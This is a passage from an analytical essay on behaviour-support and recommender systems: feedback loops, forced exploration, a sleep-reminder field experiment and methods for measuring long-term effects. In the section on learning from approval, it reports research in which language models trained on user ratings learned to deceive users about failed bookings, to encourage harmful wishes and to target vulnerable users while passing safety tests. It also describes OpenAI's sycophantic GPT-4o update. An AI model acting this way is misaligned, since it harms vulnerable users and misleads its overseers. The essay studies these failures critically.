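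| System | What users can see | How they can correct it | What they can delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default-logic design | Facts, rules and rankings | Change any of them | Any of them |
| Google's coach, preview version | Notes and chats | Tell the coach | Notes and chats, separately |
| Google Health coach, summer 2026 | Chats | Tell the coach | Chats |
| WHOOP's My Memory | Remembered details, by category | Edit or add details | Any detail |

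Short notes are easier to check than logical rules. Almost anyone can tell if the note "takes magnesium every night" is false about them, but Wolff and colleagues admit that users may be unable to oversee a complex change to the rankings. Correcting a note does not guarantee better advice, though. A rule-based app can calculate its new advice before the user accepts a change, but with a language model, the team has to test whether the old information still affects the answers, because it may also be in a saved chat or another note.

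Recording the evidence behind each note, as HabitusMem does, could prevent the supplement mistake. An evening reminder is justified if the user takes magnesium every night, but not if they only asked about it on 3 June.

### How far to trust the answers

Chen and colleagues treat users as the ultimate source on what they need and want. This makes sense for wishes, since only John can say whether he would rather swim. But in a dialogue he also makes claims about what he did and what is safe for him, and he can be wrong about both.

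People often leave out what embarrasses them. According to CLOSLER, a website for clinicians, at least half of patients with diabetes struggle to take their medicine as prescribed, and this often stays hidden in routine appointments. In one example, a clinician offers a third oral medicine to a patient already struggling with his existing ones, and the patient accepts. An app can make the same mistake if it responds to poor results with a harder plan. The guilt that some focus-group participants described would give users another reason to hide a missed dose. Asking "Which doses were hardest to take this week?" may help, because it makes missed doses easier to admit than "Did you take all your tablets?" does.

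A health professional could also help interpret the answers. Chen's interviews and experiments suggest that sharing dialogues with professionals can help with early diagnosis and sensitive subjects. How useful the information is depends on its length and presentation. But people may be less frank if they know their doctor will read the conversation, so they should be able to choose what to send.

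Users also get tired of questions. Suppose John plans three workouts a week and misses a third of them at random. An app that asks about every missed workout will question him 52 times a year. If it asks only when he misses two in a row, it will question him about 12 times. A tired user may tap the first option just to close the window, and the app will then store a false reason as if the user had confirmed it.

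The system's questions can influence the user's answers. John corrected the system when it suggested that he had lost his motivation, but a less confident user might have agreed. Multiple-choice questions can also lead users to give a wrong answer if the true reason is missing from the list.

Persuasion makes this problem worse. *Domain Modelling in Computational Persuasion for Behaviour Change in Healthcare* (2018) describes dialogues in which the software learns a user's beliefs, intentions and desires and also tries to change them. The alignment dialogue allows both too, since its second step can include persuading the user to keep to the plan. If John says he wants to stop running, hears three arguments for running and then agrees to continue, his final answer is partly a result of the system's persuasion. Chen and colleagues argue that open conversation carries less risk of manipulation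 than hidden steering. That is plausible, but John can know that the app is trying to persuade him and still give in to end the conversation. The app should therefore record his first answer before it argues, and keep both that answer and his final one.

None of this is a reason to stop asking. Most of these errors become less harmful if the system asks little, checks what it has understood and makes its changes easy to reverse:

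- **Short, regular checks.** Ask one or two questions every month or quarter, at a time the user chose, and save longer conversations for signs of a real problem. Always include "nothing has changed" and "ask me later" among the answers.
- **Confirmation of the consequence.** Before saving a change, say what it will do: "I'll suggest swimming on Tuesdays and won't suggest runs until your knee has healed." Suppose the app misunderstands 5% of answers and makes 12 changes a year. The chance of at least one wrong entry is 46%. If users catch four out of five mistakes when they see the consequence, it falls to 11%.
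- **An end date for exceptions.** Instead of asking whether a refusal is a one-off, which participants found weird, the app could offer "today", "for two weeks" and "until I change it". When the period ends, the earlier plan returns, except after an injury or illness, when the app asks first.
- **A way back.** Save the whole user model before each change, with the date and the reason. The user can then restore an exercise goal that disappeared on a sick day, including its rules and rankings.

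A system should tighten a safety limit as soon as a user reports a problem, but wait for confirmation before loosening one. If John reports pain, the app should stop suggesting runs immediately, even if he might be exaggerating, because a few unnecessary swims do little harm. If he says his knee is fine two weeks earlier than his physiotherapist expected, the app can record this and stop reminding him to swim. It should still wait for the physiotherapist to agree before suggesting runs, and tell John why, though he can still choose to run.

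## How a system that learns from its users can enlarge or repair a mistake

Users can correct only the mistakes they notice. A learning system also revises its user model automatically, based on how they respond to its support. This creates a feedback loop in which the system's output changes users' behaviour and that behaviour becomes its training data. The loop can repair a mistake without anyone having to ask the user, but it can also preserve the mistake for years or enlarge it.

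### How a wrong estimate survives

Suppose an app sends one exercise suggestion a day. A user accepts 30% of suggestions to run and would accept 50% of suggestions to swim. The app has a long record for running, so its estimate of 30% is accurate. It has suggested swimming only three times, and the user happened to be busy each time. To estimate how often the user accepts, the app calculates

(acceptances + 1) ÷ (suggestions + 2)

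This common formula stops a few early results from pushing the estimate to 0% or 100%. For swimming it gives 1 ÷ 5 = 20%. The loop then runs as follows:

1. The app compares 20% for swimming with 30% for running and suggests a run.
2. The user gets no suggestion to swim, so the app learns nothing about how they would respond to one.
3. The estimate for swimming stays at 20%, and the next day the app makes the same choice.

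After a year, the user has accepted about 110 suggestions to run, but would have accepted about 183 suggestions to swim. Nothing in the app's data contradicts its estimates. Such a start is not rare, because one in eight users who would accept half of all swimming suggestions will refuse the first three by chance.

Forced exploration breaks the loop by making the app try an option it currently rates as worse. The table shows how the estimate changes if the user accepts every second swimming suggestion.

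| Further suggestions to swim | Accepted | Estimate for swimming | App's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% | Run |
| 2 | 1 | 29% | Run |
| 4 | 2 | 33% | Swim |
| 20 | 10 | 44% | Swim |
| 100 | 50 | 49% | Swim |

The team has to force only the first four suggestions. After that, the app suggests swimming without intervention, and those suggestions correct the rest of the error.

The loop can also make a small error larger, for example when an app counts acceptances without adjusting for how often it suggested each activity. Suppose another user likes running and swimming equally and accepts half of the suggestions for each. If 60% of the app's suggestions happen to be for running at the start and 40% for swimming, running collects more acceptances. If the app then shifts ten percentage points of its suggestions each month to the activity with more acceptances, running gets all the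 suggestions after four months, and the user's record looks like that of someone who only runs.

### A sleep reminder that kept people up

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a large field experiment in which forced exploration seems to have had an unintended effect. The experiment ran on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. Each day, a typical user receives about 400 videos and spends 1.8 hours on the app.

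The platform wanted to reduce late-night use. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers, as if talking to a friend, that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform randomly assigned 10% of its registered users to the campaign. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender raised the scores of the reminder videos for these users, which made a reminder more likely to appear in their feeds but did not guarantee it. The increase ended once a user had received one reminder. The other 90% of users kept the ordinary feed.

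Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 people from each group. About 18.5% of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the campaign group than in the control group, and overall use was 2.18% higher. The campaign group's averages include the many people who never received a reminder. Among people who received one because of the campaign, the researchers estimate that late-night use rose by 93%.

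The difference shrank after the campaign but did not disappear. The table uses weekly records, which give slightly lower figures for the campaign week than the daily records.

| Week | Late-night use | Overall use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| 1 week after | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| 4 weeks after | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| 8 weeks after | +3.6% | No clear effect |

Luo and colleagues explain this with a model in which the recommender underestimates how much some users like celebrity content. It rarely shows them any, so it gets little evidence of its error. The model also includes a penalty for changing the feed, so the recommender leaves the feed as it is when its estimate changes only slightly.

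Suppose a user's ideal feed contains 60% of one type of content and the system's estimate is 20%. A normal week of data closes a tenth of the gap, which raises the estimate to 24%. If the system ignores changes of less than ten points, the feed stays the same. A campaign that shows more of this content produces better evidence. If that evidence closes half the gap, the estimate rises to 40% and the system changes the feed, which stays changed after the campaign ends.

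### Learning or novelty?

The increase lasted for weeks, although each user received at most one boosted reminder, and the feed changed across many of the platform's 38 content categories. If the novelty of seeing a celebrity had caused the increase, it should have faded quickly and stayed close to celebrity videos. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommendations for games was 3.9% higher in the campaign group, while the share for books was 2.4% lower. Categories that already appeared often in the feeds of celebrity fans tended to gain most.

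After the reminders, people played a larger proportion of their recommended videos in almost every category, with no clear link to how closely the category was related to celebrities. If the reminders had worked as advertisements for celebrities, the increase should have been especially large for celebrity-related videos. Viewing of live streams, which the campaign's ranking change did not cover, stayed the same. This makes it less likely that the reminders simply made people fonder of the platform.

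The evidence that the system learned from its users still has several weaknesses. The researchers saw the feeds but not the training process. The recommender also uses the time of day, so someone who stays up later for any reason may get a different mix of videos even if the system has learned nothing new about them. A few late nights could also have started a habit on their own.

The size of the changes is also puzzling. If the system had mainly discovered a taste for celebrities, the share of celebrity videos in recommendations should have had one of the largest increases. After the campaign it was only 0.6% higher, a much smaller rise than for games. Luo and colleagues also point out that this share rose most among people who had previously received a moderate number of celebrity videos, as their model predicts, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

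The main analysis uses eight daily records per person, and the paper does not mention adjusting for the similarity between one person's days. Without that adjustment, the results would look more certain than they are. The weekly analysis avoids this problem by using one record per person for each week. There, the late-night effect is clear in all nine weeks, but the effect on overall use after the campaign is borderline.

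The two groups also shared a recommender. If it learned from the campaign group and applied what it learned to everyone, the control group's use would have risen too, and the true effect would be larger than the measured one.

The experiment gives strong evidence that the campaign increased late-night use, and weaker evidence that the recommender's learning made the increase last. To test the effect of learning directly, the platform could run the same campaign for two groups and let the recommender learn from only one of them.

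### Better matched videos or less sleep?

Luo and colleagues mostly interpret the result as better matching because the campaign corrected the system's estimate of what people like. The rise in the proportion of videos played supports this. But their model assumes that people watch more when the feed suits them better, so it cannot represent a user who watches for another hour and later regrets it.

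The other interpretation is that the system was worse at serving people's wish to sleep. The platform considered heavy late-night use unhealthy, and the increase was concentrated between 1 and 5 a.m. But the study did not measure sleep or what users wanted. Some people awake at 3 a.m. work night shifts and may have welcomed better videos.

The two interpretations are compatible, because a system can learn a person's taste in videos accurately while ignoring their wish to be asleep. For a behaviour support system the second interpretation matters more, since the reminder was meant to help people stop. On average, the campaign failed to do that. It may have worked for a few, because campaign users who had not used the app at night in the previous week spent about 2% less time on it at night than similar people in the control group, though that difference was also borderline.

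### What simulated recommenders do to variety

Few researchers can run an experiment on a platform of this size, so many simulate the loop instead. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers to simulate two years of shopping. Each simulated customer sometimes chose from a list of 20 recommendations and sometimes independently. The researchers retrained the recommender on the new purchases at the end of each month.

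One set of simulations varied how closely people followed recommendations. When people relied on the recommendations completely, each person's purchases were spread more evenly across products than when they ignored them. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of unevenness, fell by between 11% and 35%, depending on the algorithm. But with most algorithms, the population's purchases as a whole became concentrated on fewer products. For people who bought little, the variety of purchases barely changed.

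In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) followed simulated people month by month for two years, using data from Amazon and the music service Last.fm. The variety of individuals' choices fell over time at every level of reliance on recommendations. People who relied on them heavily started with more variety but lost it in a similar pattern. Comparing people only at the end would therefore make recommendations seem to broaden their choices, and would hide the steady narrowing.

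The effect on the population depended on the algorithm and the type of product. On the Amazon data, one algorithm raised the Gini coefficient for all purchases from 0.71 to 0.95, where 1 would mean that nearly all purchases were of a single product. When people relied on this algorithm 80% of the time, they bought 36% more coffee and 86% fewer electrical outlets than when they relied on it 20% of the time. The changes in the music data were much smaller.

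A similar narrowing in a fitness app could leave a user with a single activity and nothing to switch to after an injury. But recommendations may not have caused all the narrowing in the simulation, since it occurred at every level of reliance on them, including zero. When simulated people chose independently, 40% of their options came from things they had chosen before, so the simulation's assumptions encouraged repetition.

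### Users who pull back

Real users can also react to the influence they notice. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model people who click less when recommendations change their opinions too much. Opinions lie between −1 and 1. In one version of the model, a person who clicks on a recommendation ends up with

0.4 × original opinion + 0.1 × other people's average opinion + 0.5 × recommended opinion

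A person who does not click ends up with 0.8 × their original opinion + 0.2 × other people's average.

Suppose opinions run on a scale from −1, a taste for gentle exercise, to 1, a taste for extreme training. Everyone starts at −1, and the feed always recommends extreme training. People who click every time end up at about 0.11, just past the middle of the scale. A reactive user divides their chance of clicking by 1.2 whenever their opinion has moved too far from where it started. Ten such reductions lower a 90% chance to about 15%. The chance keeps falling towards zero, and the user's opinion settles at about −0.78. It does not return all the way to −1 because other people still follow the feed and influence the user.

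People who protect themselves this way miss content they might have enjoyed. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that pulling back is the better choice for people who care enough about keeping their original opinion. In one of their simulations, a single reactive user among 100 barely changed the average click rate, so an operator might not notice that anyone had pulled back.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) similarly describes people who felt manipulated by a chatbot's flattery and then used it only for practical tasks. A health coach whose users did this would lose the conversations that reveal when a user's needs have changed.

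The opinion model has the same weakness as Kanwal and Tran's limit on influence, because it counts wanted and unwanted changes alike.

Simulations like these show what can happen, but not how often it does in real apps or whether people mind. Barlacchi and colleagues left out price, brand loyalty and the desire for novelty, and call for checks against real long-term data. The field evidence they cite is mixed. An experiment on a retail platform found that individual variety rose while collective variety fell, but studies of music streaming found that recommendations made individual listening less varied.

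### Learning from approval

A conversational coach can learn from ratings as well as clicks. A thumbs-up seems to reflect what a user wants better than watch time does, but people may also approve of flattery, false reassurance or permission to give up.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a language model learns from such ratings. They started with a small model that already had safety training. It talked to simulated users, and another language model rated its answers as those users might. Training then made answers with good ratings more likely and answers with bad ratings less likely, and the researchers repeated the cycle with the updated model. They used four settings:

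- In therapy-like conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded agreement. The model learned to encourage them.
- When a booking failed, users gave bad ratings if the model mentioned the error. It learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.
- Some users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the risks, because users who went ahead gave better ratings later in the conversation.
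- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with the user's views, however extreme.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. At first, every simulated user could be won over in this way, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers made only some of them vulnerable. Even when just 2% were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else suitable advice.

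This pattern is hard to detect. If 2% of users receive harmful advice, a team that reads conversations with 50 randomly chosen users has a 36% chance of finding none of them. The manipulative models often scored no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxic language than they did before training.

The obvious repairs only partly worked. Adding safety examples throughout training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but raised scores on safety tests, which could give a team false confidence. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better, but sometimes led the model being trained to learn subtler manipulation.

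These experiments show that approval can teach a model to harm particular users, but they don't measure how often this happens in real products. The users were simulated, and their descriptions contained strong clues, such as dependence on the chatbot. A real coaching system would rarely get such a clear description on the first day, but after a year of stored notes it might have better clues than the model in the experiments.

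### The GPT-4o update

A milder version of the problem appeared in a real product in 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter and agree with users. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

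The update combined a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before launch, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the company did not test specifically for sycophancy before launch, and people in a small trial liked the new version, so it released the update.

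OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. The problem was clear by Sunday, and the company changed the model's general instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The statement *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI later promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user ratings were good.

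The repair was fast because the change was sudden and affected very many people. If a coach became slightly more agreeable every month, its team would have no sudden change to notice. It is also unclear how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

Later research suggests that user ratings are not the only cause of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced sycophancy through each training stage of openly documented models and found that most of it arose before training on human preferences, when the models learned to predict text and then to imitate selected answers. The paper adds that blaming users' preferences draws attention away from developers' decisions. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews conflicting evidence. Some studies found sycophancy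 in models with no preference training, but another found none in OpenAI's base models. Others found that preference data reward sycophancy.

Developers can also make the problem worse by training a system to sound friendly. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), warmth training raised error rates by about 8 percentage points on ordinary questions and 11 points when the user also stated a belief. The finding is relevant to coaching systems, which developers often want to sound warm.

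These findings are compatible with the GPT-4o case. A model may be sycophantic before it learns from any user, and user ratings can then make it more so. A team that ignores thumbs-up data therefore still has to test for sycophancy, for example by checking whether its coach agrees with a user who wrongly believes they can stop taking their blood pressure tablets.

### Safeguards and what they cost

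One safeguard is to keep data from a welfare campaign out of training, but it is hard to decide how much to exclude. If the video platform had removed only the reactions to the reminders, it would have lost almost no data, but the recommender would still have learned from whatever people watched next. Removing everything the campaign group watched between 1 and 5 a.m. would have been safer, but it would have discarded the group's data for a sixth of each day. Even then, anyone who had got used to a later bedtime would have continued to affect training after the campaign.

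Excluding data can also prevent a repair. If the app ignored the answers in the swimming example, its estimate would stay at 20% even after a hundred forced suggestions. A sensible rule is to exclude the data when the campaign and the learning system have opposite aims, such as reducing late-night use and increasing viewing. When both are meant to find exercise the user will do, the app should learn from the data. If the team is unsure, it can train one version with the data and one without, and compare their recommendations before releasing either.

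When there are few alternatives, a system can use some of its suggestions to test them without losing many acceptances. Suppose the exercise app uses one suggestion in 20 to test swimming. If the user really does accept only 20% of these, the app loses about two acceptances a year. If the user would accept half, the app reaches its fourth test after about 80 days, switches to swimming, and gains roughly 57 acceptances over the rest of the year. But with eight alternatives, the app would take nearly two years to test each one four times at the same rate. The usual safety limits should apply to these tests too.

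Slower measures of welfare can reveal harm that clicks and ratings don't. For the sleep campaign, the platform could have asked a sample of people the next day whether they had gone to bed when they meant to. The team could use the answers to reject any change that improves the fast measure but worsens the slow one. Waiting for these answers would delay updates. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, so waiting four weeks before each would have taken 20 weeks in total. That delay seems acceptable for a health coach, provided that urgent safety fixes can skip the wait.

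Limits on influence work even when nobody has measured the harm. A user could set a bedtime after which the feed stops, and override it on nights when they are working. A coach's developers could choose not to reward it for users' approval in conversations about medicine, alcohol or eating disorders, where users may welcome bad advice. The coach would then improve more slowly on these subjects, and experts would need to review its answers, which costs more than collecting thumbs-up ratings. The team should also check these limits for individual users and small groups, since an average across all users could look acceptable while the coach harmed the most dependent 2%.

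## Measuring effects that build up over months

Safeguards and slow measures of welfare are useful only if the team can tell how months of support have affected people. Few studies measure this. Zhao (2026) notes in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that mobile-health studies randomise support more often than studies in other areas of medicine, but frequently measure a short-term response instead of a lasting clinical result.

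### Why the gain per prompt does not give the gain per year

HeartSteps I was a six-week micro-randomised trial of a walking app. At the start, a suggestion to move added 167 steps over the next 30 minutes. The effect then faded, and the average over the six weeks was only 35 steps, of borderline statistical significance. A team sending three suggestions a day would expect about 500 extra steps a day based on the initial effect, but only 105 based on the six-week average.

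Even 105 could be too high or too low. People who walk after a suggestion may walk less later in the day. Qian and colleagues add that the immediate effect may be too weak to alter the distal outcome, or that the designers may have misunderstood what causes what. But a suggestion that helps to start a habit does more good than can be measured in the half hour after it.

One check is to measure over a longer period. Qian and colleagues describe delayed effects, such as a planning prompt's effect on total steps over the next few days. If a prompt adds 35 steps in half an hour but none over two days, people have only changed when they walk. But longer periods contain more unrelated variation. If daily steps vary by 2,000, two-day totals vary by about 2,800, and an effect of 35 steps is hard to detect.

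In *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App*, Bell, Garnett and colleagues (2023) measured both a short-term and a longer-term effect in one trial of Drink Less, an app for people who want to cut down on alcohol. A notification at 8 p.m. made users 3.5 times as likely to open the app within the hour. But they found no significant difference in how soon people stopped using the app, whether they got a notification every day, at random or never. They may have missed a real difference, because they had 121 people in the "every day" group and 98 in the "never" group, and needed 372 in each.

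### Why comparing heavy and light users misleads

A team without a trial might compare people who use its app a lot with people who rarely open it. Suppose the app has no effect. Half its users are keen walkers who average 9,000 steps a day, and the other half average 5,000. Among the keen walkers, 80% use the app heavily, compared with 20% of the others. Heavy users then average 8,200 steps and light users 5,800, so the team would credit the app with 2,400 steps a day that it did not cause.

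Keenness is a confounder here. *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* (Švihrová, Dei Rossi and colleagues, 2025) defines a confounder as something that influences both the treatment and the outcome. Statistical adjustment can remove the effect of confounders that the team has recorded, but few apps record how keen someone is or how much free time they have.

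Without randomisation, even good data and elaborate methods may not be enough to measure long-term effects accurately. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) cites a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora that varied how many adverts people heard. Compared with the experimental results, estimates from several methods that did not use the randomisation were often biased, and some had the wrong sign.

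The comparison can also make a good app look bad, because it counts people like John, who no longer need their prompts, as light users.

### Changing one decision and keeping the rest

Randomising whether to send a prompt at each decision point avoids confounding, but a six-week trial with five decision points a day has 210 of them. Because the system either sends a prompt or doesn't at each one, there are about 10⁶³ possible sequences, so no trial can compare them all.

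Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, proposes a narrower comparison. It concerns a final outcome Y, such as average daily steps in the last week. For decision point t,

effect(t) = E[Y with a prompt at t] − E[Y with no prompt at t]

In both cases, every other decision, before and after t, follows the trial's usual random policy. The effect is called the "distal causal excursion effect" because the change at t is a brief excursion from that policy. A person who is driving at t gets no prompt in either case, so that moment contributes zero.

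The effect of a prompt includes all its later consequences. Suppose a prompt directly adds 10 steps to the final outcome, but half the time makes the person unavailable for a later prompt that would add 8 steps. If the app would have sent the later prompt with 60% probability, the effect of the first is 10 − (8 × 0.6 × 0.5) = 7.6 steps. An analysis of the proximal outcome alone would leave out the 2.4-step loss.

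The method needs three assumptions:

- One participant's prompts do not affect another's outcome, and the recorded outcome is the one that the prompts a person actually received would produce. Two participants who walk together could violate this.
- At every moment when a person is eligible, both options have a real chance of being chosen.
- Given the recorded history, the choice of prompt does not depend on anything else that affects the outcome.

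The last two hold by design in a micro-randomised trial, because the software makes the choice at random with known probabilities. They can easily fail in ordinary app data.

To estimate the effect, Qian's method in essence does the following:

1. At one decision point, take everyone who was eligible and separate those who got a prompt from those who did not.
2. Subtract from each person's final outcome a prediction based on what the researchers knew at that moment, such as recent steps and location. This removes some of the variation that has nothing to do with the prompt.
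3. Weight each person by one divided by the probability of what they received. If the chance of a prompt was 60%, a prompted person gets a weight of 1.67 and an unprompted person 2.5. The weights matter most when the probability differs between people or moments.
4. Take the difference between the two groups, and average it over all decision points, or fit a line to see how it changes during the trial.

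A wrong prediction in the second step does not bias the result in large samples, because the randomisation probabilities are known. A better prediction makes the estimate more precise. In simulations with 30 to 500 people, the bias was close to zero, and the 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

However, randomising more often does not increase the number of participants. A trial with 37 participants and 210 decision points per participant has 7,770 decisions but only 37 final outcomes.

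### How the effect depends on the sending rate

Qian gives an example in which prompts are a burden when they follow one another. Each prompt adds b to the final outcome, and each pair of consecutive prompts takes away a. If the app sends prompts independently with probability p, a typical decision in the middle of the trial has the effect

effect = b − 2ap

The factor of 2 appears because a prompt can pair with the one before it and the one after it. The total benefit per decision is roughly bp − ap². The table uses b = 10 and a = 6.

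| Chance of a prompt | Effect of one prompt | Total benefit per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.4 | 2.46 |
| 60% | 2.8 | 3.84 |
| 83% | 0 | 4.17 |
| 90% | −0.8 | 4.14 |
| 100% | −2.0 | 4.00 |

The same prompts look helpful in a trial that sends them 60% of the time and harmful in one that sends them 90% of the time, even though the service as a whole does more good at 90%. The negative effect at 90% means only that the team should send slightly fewer prompts.

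This also means that a team cannot add up the effects to get the benefit of the service. At a sending rate of 60%, multiplying the effect by the rate gives 2.8 × 0.6 = 1.68 per decision, less than half of the true benefit of 3.84. An effect of zero could mean either that the prompts are useless or that their frequency is ideal.

The immediate effect depends on the trial's policy in the same way. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) explains that the effect's sign indicates whether sending prompts more or less often than in the trial would improve the proximal outcome. A report of this effect therefore needs to include the trial's sending rate.

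### What HeartSteps I can tell us about lasting effects

Qian applied the method to data from 37 people in HeartSteps I. They were eligible for a suggestion at about 80% of the decision points, and each time they were eligible, the app sent one with 60% probability. The analysis covered suggestions from the first five weeks, and the final outcome was average daily steps in week 6.

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
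|---|---|---|
| Average effect of one suggestion | 69 steps a day | −107 to 245 |
| Effect at the first decision point | 344 steps a day | −74 to 761 |
| Change in the effect with each later decision point | −3.4 steps a day | −7.5 to 0.7 |

All of these intervals include zero, so the trial did not detect a lasting effect of the suggestions, either on average or at the start. It also did not establish that early suggestions work better than late ones.

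Qian nevertheless finds the pattern intriguing, because early suggestions seem to matter more even though they were sent longer before week 6. They might build momentum, while later ones reach people who already have a habit or have stopped paying attention. This is worth testing in a larger trial, but the first estimate is large enough to call for caution. It would mean that a single notification suggesting a few minutes of activity added 344 steps a day five weeks later, or about 2,400 over the week.

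The timing is uncertain too. The straight line reaches zero after about 100 decision points, or 20 days. A more flexible curve rises during the first week and crosses zero around the end of the second. The app also kept sending suggestions in week 6, so the outcome mixes any habit with responses to current prompts.

Judging from the width of the intervals, a similar trial would need roughly 490 people for an 80% chance of detecting a true average effect of 69 steps. It would need about 110 for the same chance of detecting an effect of 344 steps at the first decision point. If the effects were half as large, these numbers would quadruple.

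### Comparison groups that last

An excursion effect helps a team adjust its prompts, but to find out whether the whole service is worth having, the team needs to assign people to different services at the start and keep them on those services. Spruijt-Metz and colleagues gave everyone in HeartSteps II the app after a baseline week, so even a year of data can't show how much those people would have walked without it.

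A trial can randomise both a long-term schedule and individual prompts. Qian and colleagues describe BariFit, a 120-day trial for people who had had weight-loss surgery. At the start, researchers randomly chose whether each person would get a step goal every day or have about one day a week without a goal, which let them compare the two schedules over the whole trial. The software also randomised individual activity suggestions during the trial to measure their effect over the next 30 minutes.

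Online platforms do something similar with long-term holdouts, randomly chosen users who keep the old version for months or years while others get the new one. Sigerson and colleagues collected the experience of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most experiments on these platforms last between three days and three months. The experts largely agreed that a short-term gain rarely turns into a long-term loss. For example, in an analysis of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the one after two months in 95% of cases.

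There are exceptions, especially when a change affects the quality of what people see. The table lists some that Sigerson and colleagues report, along with one case where the effect only shrank.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
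| Facebook weakened its quality rules for some users | More activity after a month | Less activity after two years |
| Pinterest added notification badges | Daily users up 7% | Daily users up 2.5% |

The notification experiment is the closest to behaviour support. A team that stopped it after a few weeks would have concluded that people needed more notifications. But Sigerson and colleagues take the result from the company's own account and do not give the size of either change. The experts also suspect that published work overstates how common reversals are, because reversals are more interesting.

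A system can send fewer notifications without losing their benefit by choosing those that change what people do. Meta (2022) reported that selecting Instagram notifications by their incremental effect, instead of by how likely people were to click, substantially reduced the number sent with no decline in engagement. Likewise, a fitness app could avoid sending walking reminders to people who are about to walk anyway.

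Platforms mostly judge these experiments by use, but they could also measure welfare. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) drew on a nine-year experiment in which a group of Facebook users saw no adverts in their feeds. It estimated how much 53,083 users benefited from Facebook through incentives to deactivate it, and found no significant difference between those who saw adverts and those who did not. A behaviour support system could keep a holdout group for a year and compare its members with other users on sleep, activity and wellbeing instead of app use.

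A long holdout also has problems. The team will probably update the new version during the year, so the comparison measures the whole series of updates. If both groups share a learning algorithm, as in the sleep-reminder experiment, the groups may become more alike. Sigerson and colleagues point out that teams tend to end experiments early when the effects are very good or very bad, so long experiments are not typical.

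### Testing what users have learned

A holdout shows that two groups differ after several months, but it doesn't show why. People may be responding to today's prompts, or months of prompts may have changed them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe two ways to distinguish these effects. They developed the methods at Google to study whether people learn to ignore search adverts.

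The simpler method adds a post-period, in which both groups get the same treatment after several months of different ones. Any difference that remains must come from the earlier treatments. For a walking app, the team could give everyone two prompts a week for a month. If people who used to get daily prompts now ignore more prompts than the other group, daily prompting has made them less responsive. If they walk more than the other group on days without prompts, they may have formed a habit.

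The post-period gives no results until the treatment ends. The second method gives them earlier by adding a fresh random sample every day. People in the sample get the new treatment for that day only, and on other days they almost always get the old one. Comparing them with people who have had the new treatment all along shows how prolonged exposure has changed behaviour. Google used cookies, which identify browsers, in place of people.

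Suppose an app wants to increase its prompts from one a day to three, and counts the walks that follow them after three months:

| Group | Walks per person per day |
|---|---|
| One prompt a day throughout | 0.30 |
| Three prompts, today only | 0.75 |
| Three prompts a day for three months | 0.45 |

The immediate effect of three prompts is a gain of 0.45 walks. What people have learned reduces this by 0.30, leaving a lasting gain of 0.15. An experiment of a few days would have overstated the lasting benefit threefold.

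Google found that people's willingness to click adverts moved gradually towards a new level that depended on the quality of the adverts they had seen. It then cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and reports that this was good for both users and the business. Short experiments had suggested that more adverts would bring in more money.

The daily samples need a large pool of users. Sampling 500 people a day for 90 days, using each person only once, requires 45,000 people. Most health services have too few users for this and will have to rely on the post-period. Hohnhold and colleagues measured learning only for whole groups, so their methods do not identify which users have stopped paying attention.

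### Predicting the long run from early results

Many teams cannot wait a year for every decision, so they use a surrogate, an early measure that stands in for a later one. A surrogate index uses one or more early measures to predict the long-term outcome. Suppose past users who were active for 10 minutes more than average in week 3 were active for 6 minutes a week more than average in month 12. If a new feature adds 20 active minutes in week 3, the index predicts that it will add 12 minutes a week in month 12.

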